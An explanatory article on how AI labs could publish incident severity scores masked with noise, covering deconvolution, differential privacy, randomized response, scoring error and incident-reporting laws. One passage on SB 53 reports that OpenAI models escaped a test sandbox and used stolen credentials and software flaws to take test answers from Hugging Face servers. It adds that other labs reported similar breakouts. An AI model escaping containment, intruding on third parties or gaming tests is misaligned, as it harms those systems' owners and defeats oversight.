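# Noise-Masked Incident Severity Data from AI Labs: Recovering Quantiles When the Noise Law Is Disclosed

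## What a lab would publish, and what an outsider would do with it

Noise masking is a way to publish confidential numbers by adding a random amount to each one and releasing only the altered values. A reader who knows the probability law behind the random amounts can estimate how the original numbers are distributed, although each original stays uncertain. Statistical agencies use methods of this kind for sensitive data such as incomes and medical records. AI companies seldom release their internal records of incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. They could use noise masking to publish data from these records.

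A lab would give each incident in its file a severity score, add noise to every score, and publish the masked scores together with the exact law of the noise. If the lab discloses the whole masking rule, including any clipping or rounding it applied after adding the noise, an outsider can in principle recover the quantiles of the true scores, such as the median or the score that only one incident in ten exceeds. The precision depends on the number of records and the strength of the noise, and it can be poor with a few hundred records and strong noise. Noise mild enough to leave the quantiles usable may not hide the worst incidents, because their scores lie so far above the others.

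### Why quantiles of severity

A quantile is the score at or below which a stated share of the records falls. If ten incidents have scores of 2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 20, 35 and 90, the median is 8.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth scores, and the 90th percentile is 35, since nine of the ten incidents score 35 or less. The distribution function gives the share of records at or below each score, so its value at 12 is 0.7. An outsider who has this function can get any quantile by finding the score at which the function reaches the wanted share.

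An outsider would learn little from a bare count of these incidents. Counts rise with the number of users and with the effort a lab puts into detection, so a lab that improves its monitoring may report more incidents even while its systems become safer. The average, 18.7, is also a poor guide, because seven of the ten incidents lie below it and it would be 10.8 without the single score of 90. If one lab has 400 incidents all scored 20, and another has 360 scored 10 and 40 scored 110, both average 20, but their 95th percentiles are 20 and 110.

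Quantiles also suit scores whose spacing is partly a matter of judgment. If a lab stretched the upper end of its scale, the average would change but the median would not. However, quantiles still depend on which incidents the lab records. A lab that logs every trivial anomaly lowers all its quantiles, and an outsider cannot tell from the scores alone that it has done so.

### What labs share about incidents

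The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* covers 13 organizations and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It concludes that the public still does not know how prevalent harms and serious incidents are. Companies do report child sexual abuse material that users generate or upload, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. The Partnership rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate for the leading organizations and limited for the rest. As of December 2026, no AI lab is known to have published severity scores masked with noise.

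In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) looked back on eight years of work on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, and asked why companies do not share their own incidents. Part of the reason is legal, because a plaintiff suing for damages in tort has to establish a harm, and an incident file lists harms. The plaintiff's lawyers can obtain a frank internal account of a failure through legal discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. McGregor pointed to March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while roughly two thousand other suits awaited the outcome. Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

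Masking addresses only part of this worry. Noise hides each incident's exact score from readers, but the lab keeps the original file, and a court can still order the lab to produce it. Publication would also confirm that the file exists and reveal how many incidents it holds. Masking protects the scores from people who can see only the published file, such as a competitor, or a customer trying to match a score to an event it already knows about.

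In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared incident reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. A company will not readily volunteer its failures to an agency that can fine it, for example. Masked severity scores serve neither goal fully. They don't describe causes, so engineers at other companies learn little about prevention, and they don't identify any event for which someone could demand redress. But they could show whether a lab's incidents are mostly trivial, and whether the most severe ones are getting worse from year to year.

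In March 2025, the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety-relevant information with one another. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have since piloted it. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 12, 2026) says the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The agreement does not include publishing severity statistics.

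The same brief warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. It also recommends that near misses and less severe incidents be reported voluntarily, arguing that overly broad mandatory triggers would discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in narrow reporting duties. Near misses and minor incidents probably make up most of any lab's file, so if reporting them stays voluntary, the lower and middle severity quantiles will become public only if labs choose to release them.

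On August 4, 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition then one week old, published a draft proposal for a wider voluntary channel called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a body that would confidentially collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify the affected organizations, and look for recurring control failures. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other Alliance members wrote the draft, using NASA's confidential aviation reporting system as a model.

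Under the proposal described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have four business days to send SAFE a first confidential report. They would publish a preliminary account of the facts within 30 days, where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90. They would have to report an AI system that accessed a third party's system without authorization even if they had believed the environment was a simulation. Companies would have no formal safe harbor (legal protection) for disclosing damaging details.

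An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". However, SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported on the day of the proposal that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the labs with the most relevant records, had not joined. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments. Under the proposal, SAFE would publish tests, detection rules and guidance if it begins work. These would help defenders but would not show the public how severe incidents generally are.

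### What the law makes labs report

California has gone furthest toward a public summary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

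The threshold for reporting an incident is high. Unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the act limits that term to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The last kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

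Events in July 2026 showed how much can fall below this line. During an internal test, two OpenAI models escaped their sandbox and used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of them triggered the law either. OpenAI, which had made its own incident public, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

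Outsiders will see little of what the state receives. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. Beginning January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The provision does not require the Office to publish the report, and the Office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, gives the same first due date. CalMatters (2025) noted that anonymization will limit what the report reveals about particular models.

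The summary is unlikely to contain severity quantiles. Under the act, a report to the state must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The act does not require a severity score, so the Office would have to assign scores itself. It would also have very few incidents to work with, all from the extreme end of the severity range.

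New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the subjects that all three states cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. At the federal level, McGregor describes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026 that would define the kinds of AI incident and set up a path to national reporting.

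The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act's recitals describe serious incidents as events leading to death or serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, or serious damage to property or the environment. The Commission has issued a template for reports on general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

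A separate duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as those in critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the deadline is 15 days in general, 10 if the incident may have caused a death, and two for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Both European duties require sending information to authorities, and none of these laws requires a lab to publish masked scores.

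### How noise hides a score and keeps the distribution

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that let an organization release data without exposing the individuals or firms in them. Sinha (2012) lists the common methods as swapping values between records, multiple imputation (replacing real values with simulated ones), top and bottom coding, and adding noise. Top coding replaces every value above a cutoff with the cutoff itself, so a severity of 90 might appear as "60 or more". This protects the worst incidents well but removes the part of the distribution that outsiders most want to see. Adding noise blurs the upper end but keeps it in the file.

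To mask a true score X with additive noise, the lab draws a random number Y from a known distribution, independently of X, and publishes Z = X + Y. Ghatak and Roy (2018), in *Estimation of True Quantiles from Quantitative Data Obfuscated with Additive Noise*, showed how to estimate the quantiles of the true scores from such masked values. One of their examples uses the marks of 445 students at the Indian Statistical Institute, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 100. They chose the noise so that a masked mark would be within 200 points of the true one 95% of the time. One student's masked mark was 733.93, which puts the true mark between 533.93 and 933.93 with 95% confidence. Ghatak and Roy acknowledge that this is already a disclosure, since a reader previously knew only that the mark was between 0 and 1,000.

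An outsider who knows how the noise was added can estimate the distribution of true scores even when some individual scores stay uncertain. Suppose three quarters of a lab's incidents have a true score of 2 and the rest have a true score of 4, and the lab adds or subtracts 1 on the toss of a coin. A masked 1 must come from a 2 and a masked 5 from a 4, but a masked 3 can come from either. In a large file, the shares of 1s, 3s and 5s will be close to 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8. An outsider who knows about the coin can double the share of 1s and conclude that about three quarters of the true scores are 2. For a single incident with a masked score of 3, the outsider can say only that the odds are three to one in favor of a 2. Masked scores of 1 and 5 reveal the true score exactly, which is a reason to prefer noise without a fixed limit.

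Convolution is the operation that turns the distributions of X and Y into the distribution of their sum, and deconvolution is the work of undoing it. For continuous scores, Ghatak and Roy write the convolution as

H(z) = ∫ G(z − y) f(y) dy,

where G is the distribution function of the true scores, H that of the masked scores, and f the density of the noise. In words, the share of masked scores at or below z is an average, over all possible noise draws y, of the share of true scores at or below z − y. The outsider can estimate H from the published file and knows f from the lab's disclosure. The unknown is G.

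The equation is easier to handle with characteristic functions. The characteristic function of X is the Fourier transform of its distribution, and at each frequency s it equals the average of e^(isX), where i is the square root of −1. Its values at low frequencies reflect the broad shape of the distribution, and those at high frequencies reflect the fine detail. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions, so the outsider can in principle divide the one for Z by the one for Y to get the one for X.

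The division also amplifies sampling error. Laplace noise has density f(y) = e^(−|y|/b)/(2b), which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, and its characteristic function is 1/(1 + b²s²). With b = 10, this function equals 1/2 at s = 0.1 and 1/101 at s = 1, so dividing by it doubles the error at the lower frequency and multiplies the error at the higher one by 101. For normal noise with the same standard deviation, the factor at s = 1 exceeds 10^43, so normal noise is far harder to undo. Statisticians call Laplace noise "ordinary smooth" and normal noise "supersmooth".

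How much does a masked score give away? Differential privacy puts a limit on it with a number, the privacy budget ε. In its local form the lab adds noise to every record, and the requirement is that for any two possible true scores x and x′, and any set S of published values,

P(Z in S | X = x) ≤ e^ε · P(Z in S | X = x′).

With ε = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 10%, so the published value barely helps a reader tell x from x′. With ε = 1 they can differ by a factor of 2.7, and with ε = 10 by a factor of about 22,000, so the bound barely restricts them.

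The central form applies the same kind of bound to a published statistic instead of to each record. If a lab publishes the number of incidents that score above 50, changing one record changes the count by at most 1, so Laplace noise with b = 1/ε is enough. For ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 incidents. The central form needs much less noise for the same ε, but outsiders get only the statistics that the lab chose to compute. Without an auditor or some form of secure computation, they also have to trust that the lab computed them honestly.

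### An invented file of 400 incidents

In a made-up example, a lab holds 400 incident records. The true scores are i.i.d., meaning each is drawn independently from the same distribution, here an exponential with mean 20. Most incidents are minor, and the share scoring above x shrinks as e^(−x/20). The scale has no upper limit. The lab adds Laplace noise with scale b = 10 to each score. The noise has a standard deviation of 14.1, and 95% of the draws lie within 30 points of zero, so an incident with a true score of 15 could easily appear as 5 or 30.

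On average one masked score in six is negative, or about 67 of the 400, although no true score is. The quantiles shift as well:

| Share of scores below | True score | Masked score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | −5.1 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 13.9 | 15.9 |
| 75% | 27.7 | 31.9 |
| 90% | 46.1 | 51.2 |
| 99% | 92.1 | 97.8 |

These are process quantiles, which describe the process that produces incidents. The lab's 400 records have their own quantiles, called file quantiles. Even without noise, the file quantiles would typically differ from the true-score column by about one point at the median and three at the 90th percentile.

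An outsider who ignored the noise would overstate the 90th percentile by about five points and place the mildest tenth of incidents at scores outside the scale. These errors do not shrink as the file grows, because they come from the noise law rather than chance. For Laplace noise, a short formula that uses only the masked scores and b removes these errors but increases the random error.

Masking hides small differences between single incidents but not large ones. Two incidents whose true scores differ by 10 points are hard to tell apart in the masked file, because no published value is more than 2.7 times as likely under one score as under the other. Scores have no upper limit, so this ratio has no bound over the whole scale, and the file does not meet the local privacy condition for any finite ε. Even capping scores at 100 would only bring ε down to 10. The highest of the 400 true scores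 is about 131 on average. If its masked score is 130, a reader cannot tell whether the incident scored 110 or 140, but can be nearly certain that it was far worse than the median incident, which scored 14.

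## Turning incidents and evaluation results into scores that can be masked

The invented lab began with 400 records that already had scores. A real lab has to decide what counts as a record and how to score it, and these decisions can change the published quantiles more than the noise does.

### What counts as one record

A lab could keep one record for each incident, each report of an incident, or each affected user. In an evaluation, where a lab tests its own model, a record could be a single test item or the model's total score. Suppose 90 incidents scored 5 and harmed one user each, while 10 incidents scored 60 and harmed 90 users each. The median severity is 5 with one record per incident but 60 with one record per affected user, because the ten worse incidents account for 900 of the 990 users.

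Reports are a poor unit because incidents that attract more attention tend to get more of them. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted over 750 incidents in that database and more than 3,000 reports about them. A lab that kept one record per user complaint would similarly give most weight to the failures that users noticed most.

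Duplicates can greatly inflate the count in a small file. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches in the OECD's news-based monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general. In the AI Incident Database they found 12 matches, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Two broad entries, one based on OpenAI's own figures for users showing signs of suicidal thinking, accounted for nearly all of that total.

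The lab has to merge duplicates before it adds noise, because outsiders cannot do so afterwards. Two copies of an incident with a score of 40 might appear in the masked file as 31 and 52, and nothing would connect them. Leftover duplicates also break the assumption that records are independent.

Merging requires a rule for when two events are the same incident. The OECD's definition, quoted in full in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), covers an "event, circumstance or series of events", so related events can count as one incident or several. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) shows how this choice affects severity scores. At its peak, xAI's Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one such image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while the whole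 episode rates 4 or 5. A lab that kept one record per image would therefore record the episode as thousands of 2s and 3s instead of a single 4 or 5.

DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, requires firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause. An AI lab could adopt the same rule and publish it with the masked file. The lab would still have no good way to record harms without a beginning or an end. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions" and cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rate tracked over time describes such a harm better than a severity score.

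### Severity scales in use

MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave experts a five-level scale when it asked them to forecast harm from AI through 2030. The scale covers ten types of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Financial loss | Physical harm | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | under $10,000 | minor injuries at most | contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | up to 1,000 people |
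| 3 Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties | up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | mass casualties, up to 1 million | more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | $100 billion and up | more than 1 million deaths | global loss of privacy |

A loss of $50 billion fits no level, since level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. The more practical problem for a lab is that most everyday incidents would probably land in level 1, so the quantiles would provide little information.

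The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a related scale for single incidents, with five levels in each of 13 categories of harm. The levels are not comparable across categories. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025), who built the original tool, does not claim that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for physical harm. A lab that wants one score per incident therefore needs a rule for combining categories. Taking the highest level is simple, but it ignores how many categories an incident affects. Gomez and colleagues found two incidents that reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated both as severe.

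Scoring also requires a rule for near misses. Under the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an older scale that runs from negligible to critical, annotators rate harm that nearly occurred as if it had occurred. They rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and left 16 as unclear. A lab that scored only actual harm would get lower quantiles from the same events. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines three tiers of actual harm (incident, serious incident and disaster) and uses separate terms for hazards.

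China has a severity scale written for AI companies. Digital Policy Alert (2024) reported that a draft guide from the national cybersecurity standards committee sorted security incidents at generative AI services into four levels, with "particularly severe" at the top. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the final guide ranks severity partly by the importance of the affected services and data and partly by the size of the business losses.

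### How the scale changes the effect of noise

Dollar losses and numbers of people affected have no upper limit, and a few huge values dominate the data. Noise large enough to mask a $10 million loss would swamp every $10,000 loss. Adding noise to the logarithms of the values avoids this problem. Mengesha and colleagues similarly model harm totals as log-normal because such totals are positive and can range over orders of magnitude.

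With base-10 logarithms and Laplace noise of scale b = 0.3, 95% of the draws lie within 0.9 of zero, a factor of about 8 in dollars. A $50,000 loss would then usually appear as between $6,300 and $400,000, and the range for a $50 million loss would be proportionally as wide. The outsider recovers the quantiles of the logarithms and converts them back to dollars. This works because the median of the logarithms is the logarithm of the median, which is not true of averages. Errors in the dollar figures are also proportional, so a standard error of 0.1 in the recovered logarithm makes the dollar figure uncertain by about 26%. A loss of zero has no logarithm, so the lab has to handle incidents without losses separately.

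Evaluation scores usually have limits, such as 0 and 100. If a model scores 97 and the lab adds Laplace noise with b = 10, the masked score exceeds 100 in 37% of draws. The outsider's formulas require the unclipped score, and clipping it to 100 would make the noise depend on the true score. The limits keep ε finite. On a 100-point scale, b = 50 gives ε = 2, but the noise then has a standard deviation of 71 points.

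Bounded noise exposes records at the ends of the scale, as the coin toss did. Naha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Obfuscation of Discrete data*, added a random whole number from 0 to 10 to classes numbered 0 to 12, so a masked value of 0 or 22 revealed the true class. In a test on household sizes, they hid the upper extreme by recording every masked value above 22 as 22. The recovered distribution stayed close to the true one up to about the 99th percentile but omitted the largest households. The test used almost 2.5 million households, and a lab with 400 incidents should expect a much less accurate recovery.

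Many files have a pile of records at exactly 0 or 100. The tracker counts an incident with no reported harm of a given type as "negligible", and the MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that only one incident has scored above that level for direct environmental damage. Noise spreads such a pile into a hump. If 60% of incidents score exactly 0 and the rest follow the exponential distribution of the invented file, the true median is 0, but the masked median with b = 10 is 4.1.

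The height of the pile at 0 is hard to recover. If a share p of the records scores 0, the characteristic function of the true scores is p + (1 − p)φ(s), where φ is the characteristic function of the remaining scores and goes to zero at high frequencies. Only p remains there, so the pile is clearest at high frequencies, but dividing by the noise's characteristic function also amplifies sampling error most at those frequencies. If the outsider already knows that there is a pile at 0, estimating p directly as part of a model is better. A lab could also avoid the problem by publishing levels, with "no harm" as one of them.

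Levels such as 1 to 4 are ordered labels, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. Adding Laplace noise to them produces values like 2.7 or −1.3 that don't match any level. Reaching ε = 1.95 on a four-level scale would require noise with a standard deviation of 2.2 levels. A lab can instead replace some of the levels at random.

### Randomized response for ordered levels

Survey researchers invented randomized response in the 1960s for questions that people might not answer truthfully. A respondent uses a chance device to decide whether to give the true answer or another one, so no single answer is incriminating, and the researcher corrects the totals afterwards. When the holder of the data does the randomizing after collecting it, as a lab would, statisticians call it the post-randomization method (PRAM). Gouweleeuw, Kooiman and colleagues developed PRAM at Statistics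 Netherlands as the categorical counterpart of adding noise to numbers (*Post Randomisation for Statistical Disclosure Control*, 1998). The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for European statistical offices, still treats PRAM and noise addition as separate methods.

The masking rule is a table of probabilities. Write p(u, v) for the chance that the lab publishes level v when the true level is u. The expected share of published records at level v is then

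P(Z = v) = Σ p(u, v) · P(X = u),

with the sum running over all true levels u. There is one such equation for each level, so a four-level scale gives four equations with four unknown shares. Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Randomized Response*, give the general solution, which is to multiply the published shares by the inverse of the transposed table. The inverse exists only if the table is nonsingular. If levels 3 and 4 had identical rows, for example, no one could tell them apart in the masked file.

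Suppose a lab keeps each true level with probability 0.7 and otherwise publishes one of the other three, each with probability 0.1. The equations become very simple. A level with true share π has an expected published share of 0.7π + 0.1(1 − π), or 0.1 + 0.6π, so the outsider recovers the true share as (observed − 0.1)/0.6. With 400 records:

| Level | True share | Expected published share | Standard error of recovered share |
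|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 46% | 4.2 points |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 3.6 points |
| 3 | 12% | 17.2% | 3.1 points |
| 4 | 3% | 11.8% | 2.7 points |

An outsider who took the masked file at face value would think the worst level was nearly four times as common as it is. The correction removes this bias but leaves an estimate of 3% with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 0.9 points without masking. The standard error is 2.5 points if the outsider wants only the share in the lab's own file, rather than in the process behind it. Reducing the standard error from 2.7 points to 1 point would take about 2,900 records.

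The estimate for level 4 would be negative roughly 12% of the time, when fewer than 10% of the published records happen to show that level. Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas point out that the inversion can return shares below 0 or above 1, and that other methods can force a proper distribution. Rounding negative estimates up to zero is harmless in a single file, but a reader who rounds before averaging many files will overstate the share of the worst incidents.

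Adding up the shares gives the quantiles. In this example, 85% of incidents are at level 2 or below and 97% are at level 3 or below, so the 90th percentile is level 3. An outsider working from the masked file would wrongly put it at level 2 about one time in ten.

No published level is more than 0.7/0.1 = 7 times as likely under one true level as under another, so ε = ln 7, or about 1.95. The lab would publish about 47 records at level 4, but only about eight of them would truly belong there, so a competitor who saw a 4 in the file could conclude little about that incident.

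The same method works for evaluation items that a model passes or fails, with two levels instead of four.

### Scoring error

Gouweleeuw and colleagues describe post-randomization as deliberate misclassification with probabilities that the analyst knows. Scores also contain accidental misclassification, whose probabilities nobody knows. Let W be the severity that a large panel of careful reviewers would settle on, and U the error in the score the lab assigned. The "true score" X is W + U, and the masked score is W + U + Y. The disclosed noise law describes only Y, so an outsider can recover the distribution of assigned scores but not that of W.

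This error can be larger than the uncertainty from masking. Suppose the careful panel would find the shares of 60, 25, 12 and 3%, and one in five of the lab's ratings is off by one level, with errors at levels 2 and 3 equally likely to go up or down. The assigned shares are then 50.5, 33.2, 12.7 and 3.6%. The share at level 1 is 9.5 points too low, more than twice the standard error from the masked file, and collecting more records would not correct this error.

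An error rate of one in five is realistic. In spot checks of an early version of the tracker, Mylius found that its severity rating differed from a human's by 1 or 2 points for about 20% of incidents, and by much more for a few. Disagreement was more common for harms whose ratings depend on wording and judgment than for those with numerical thresholds.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more careful pilot. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents for the severity of 10 types of harm, giving 100 ratings each. They used only the raw reports and the instructions that the tracker gives to language models. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus ratings. The Initiative compared eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot against these ratings.

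The pilot measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. This divides the average squared difference between two raters' scores by the average if their scores were paired at random, then subtracts the result from 1. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two experts reached only 0.31 on severity, so their average squared difference was 69% of what random pairing would produce. Their agreement was higher, at 0.56, on the EU AI Act's risk tiers.

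With the original instructions, several models agreed with the experts' consensus on severity at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other (0.31). That baseline is low, and the comparison favors the models because a consensus contains fewer individual slips than either reviewer's own ratings. On the EU risk tiers, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance. After the Initiative revised the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on all five classification tasks, but it was tested on the same 10 incidents that had guided the revision.

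The Initiative also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Averaged over the five tasks, Opus 4.6 repeated its classification 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Yet Haiku was among the models that most clearly beat the severity baseline. A lab using such a model could score each incident several times and take the median, which would reduce random error but not a consistent bias toward harsh or mild ratings.

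Evaluation results have the same weakness. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model rated the harm in simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 5. It agreed with one human annotator 87% of the time and with another 80% of the time on whether a conversation was harmful, but the kappas were only 0.33 and 0.39. When most cases fall into one category, two raters often agree by chance, so they can have a high agreement rate even if they distinguish the categories poorly. The low kappa in the tracker pilot may have a similar cause, since most incidents involve only a few of the ten types of harm.

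A change of rater can be mistaken for a change in the incidents. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared human and model ratings of 5,990 comments for qualities such as insult and violence. Humans and models ranked the comments very similarly (correlation 0.92), but models differed in how severely they rated, and across 34 models this severity correlated with a general capability index (r = 0.52). A lab that upgraded its scoring model between two releases could therefore shift every quantile without any change in its incidents. To keep the releases comparable, it would have to rescore the old records with the new model or keep using the old model for scoring.

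A lab has better evidence than a public tracker, because it holds the logs and the tracker relies mostly on press reports. It could also measure its own scoring error by having a panel rescore some of the records and publishing a table of how often records assigned to each level turned out to belong at another. Outsiders could then correct for these errors by inverting the table, as they invert the masking rule. The panel would need to rescore every record at the top levels (60 of the 400 in the four-level example) and a random share of the rest, because without that share it would never review a severe incident that the lab first rated as minor.

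## Choosing the noise and deciding whether to disclose its law

After scoring its records, a lab has to choose a family of noise distributions, such as the normal or the Laplace, and then a scale. The noise should leave each score uncertain but let outsiders recover the distribution of all the scores. These aims conflict, and some families serve both much better than others.

### Uniform, normal, Laplace and gamma noise

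The table compares four noise families, each scaled so that 95% of draws lie within 30 points of zero, as in the invented file. The last two columns show the factor by which the sampling error grows when an outsider divides by the noise's characteristic function. A frequency of s = 0.1 corresponds to features of the distribution about 63 points wide, and s = 0.25 to features about 25 points wide.

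| Noise | Standard deviation | Chance that masked score is within 5 points of true score | Error multiplier at s = 0.1 | Error multiplier at s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from −31.6 to 31.6 | 18.2 | 16% | 190 | 7.9 |
| Normal | 15.3 | 26% | 3.2 | 1,500 |
| Laplace, b = 10 | 14.1 | 39% | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Two-sided gamma, shape 0.8 | 13.9 | 46% | 1.8 | 4.5 |

Uniform and normal noise leave fewer masked scores close to the true ones, but each has a very large multiplier at one of the two frequencies. Laplace and gamma noise are easier to undo but hide small differences less well.

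With Laplace noise, doubling a high frequency multiplies the error by about four, which a larger file can offset. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, the error at frequency s is multiplied by e^(σ²s²/2), and doubling s raises that multiplier to the fourth power. No realistic number of incidents can offset this growth, so outsiders can recover only the broad shape of the distribution.

Ghatak and Roy encountered this problem with their method, which smooths the masked scores with a normal curve of width w before dividing out the noise. Together, the two steps multiply the component at each frequency s by e^(−(w² − σ²)s²/2), which shrinks as s grows only if w is larger than σ. In the invented file, their rule for choosing w would allow normal noise with a standard deviation of at most about 5 points, a third of the amount in the table.

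Uniform noise between −c and c has the characteristic function sin(cs)/(cs), which is zero at every nonzero integer multiple of π/c. With c = 31.6, the first zero is at s = 0.0995, which is why the multiplier at s = 0.1 is as large as 190. At a zero, the masked scores contain no information about the true scores, and division cannot restore it.

There is a way around the division. Let G be the distribution function of the true scores, h the density of the masked scores, and a = 2c the width of the noise. Ghatak and Roy showed that

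G(x) = a·h(x − a/2) + a·h(x − 3a/2) + a·h(x − 5a/2) + …

The outsider has to estimate h at each of these points, and the errors accumulate toward the upper end of the scale. In some simulations the estimated distribution function went down as the score went up, which is impossible for a real distribution function. This never happened with Laplace noise, although Ghatak and Roy could not prove that it never would. The 80th percentile in their file of student marks was 786, and they estimated it as 831 with uniform noise and 810 with Laplace noise.

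The two-sided gamma family includes Laplace noise as a special case. Its density is

f(y) = |y|^(k−1) e^(−|y|/η) / (2Γ(k)η^k),

where k is the shape, η the scale and Γ the gamma function. With k = 1 this is Laplace noise with b = η. Ghatak, Sengupta and Roy (2022), in *Optimal Gamma density to Obfuscate Quantitative data with Added Noise*, derived its characteristic function, (1 + η²s²)^(−k/2) · cos(k·arctan(ηs)). When k is below 1, this falls only like 1/s^k, so the noise is easier to undo than Laplace noise. When k is above 1, the cosine reaches zero at a finite frequency, which causes the same trouble as with uniform noise. The drawback of a shape below 1 is that the density is infinite at y = 0, so many masked scores barely differ from the true ones.

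### Setting the scale

Ghatak and Roy's 2018 rule asks the lab to choose a distance t and a small probability δ, and then requires the noise to stay within t with probability 1 − δ. Laplace noise exceeds t in size with probability e^(−t/b). Setting this equal to δ gives

b = −t / ln δ.

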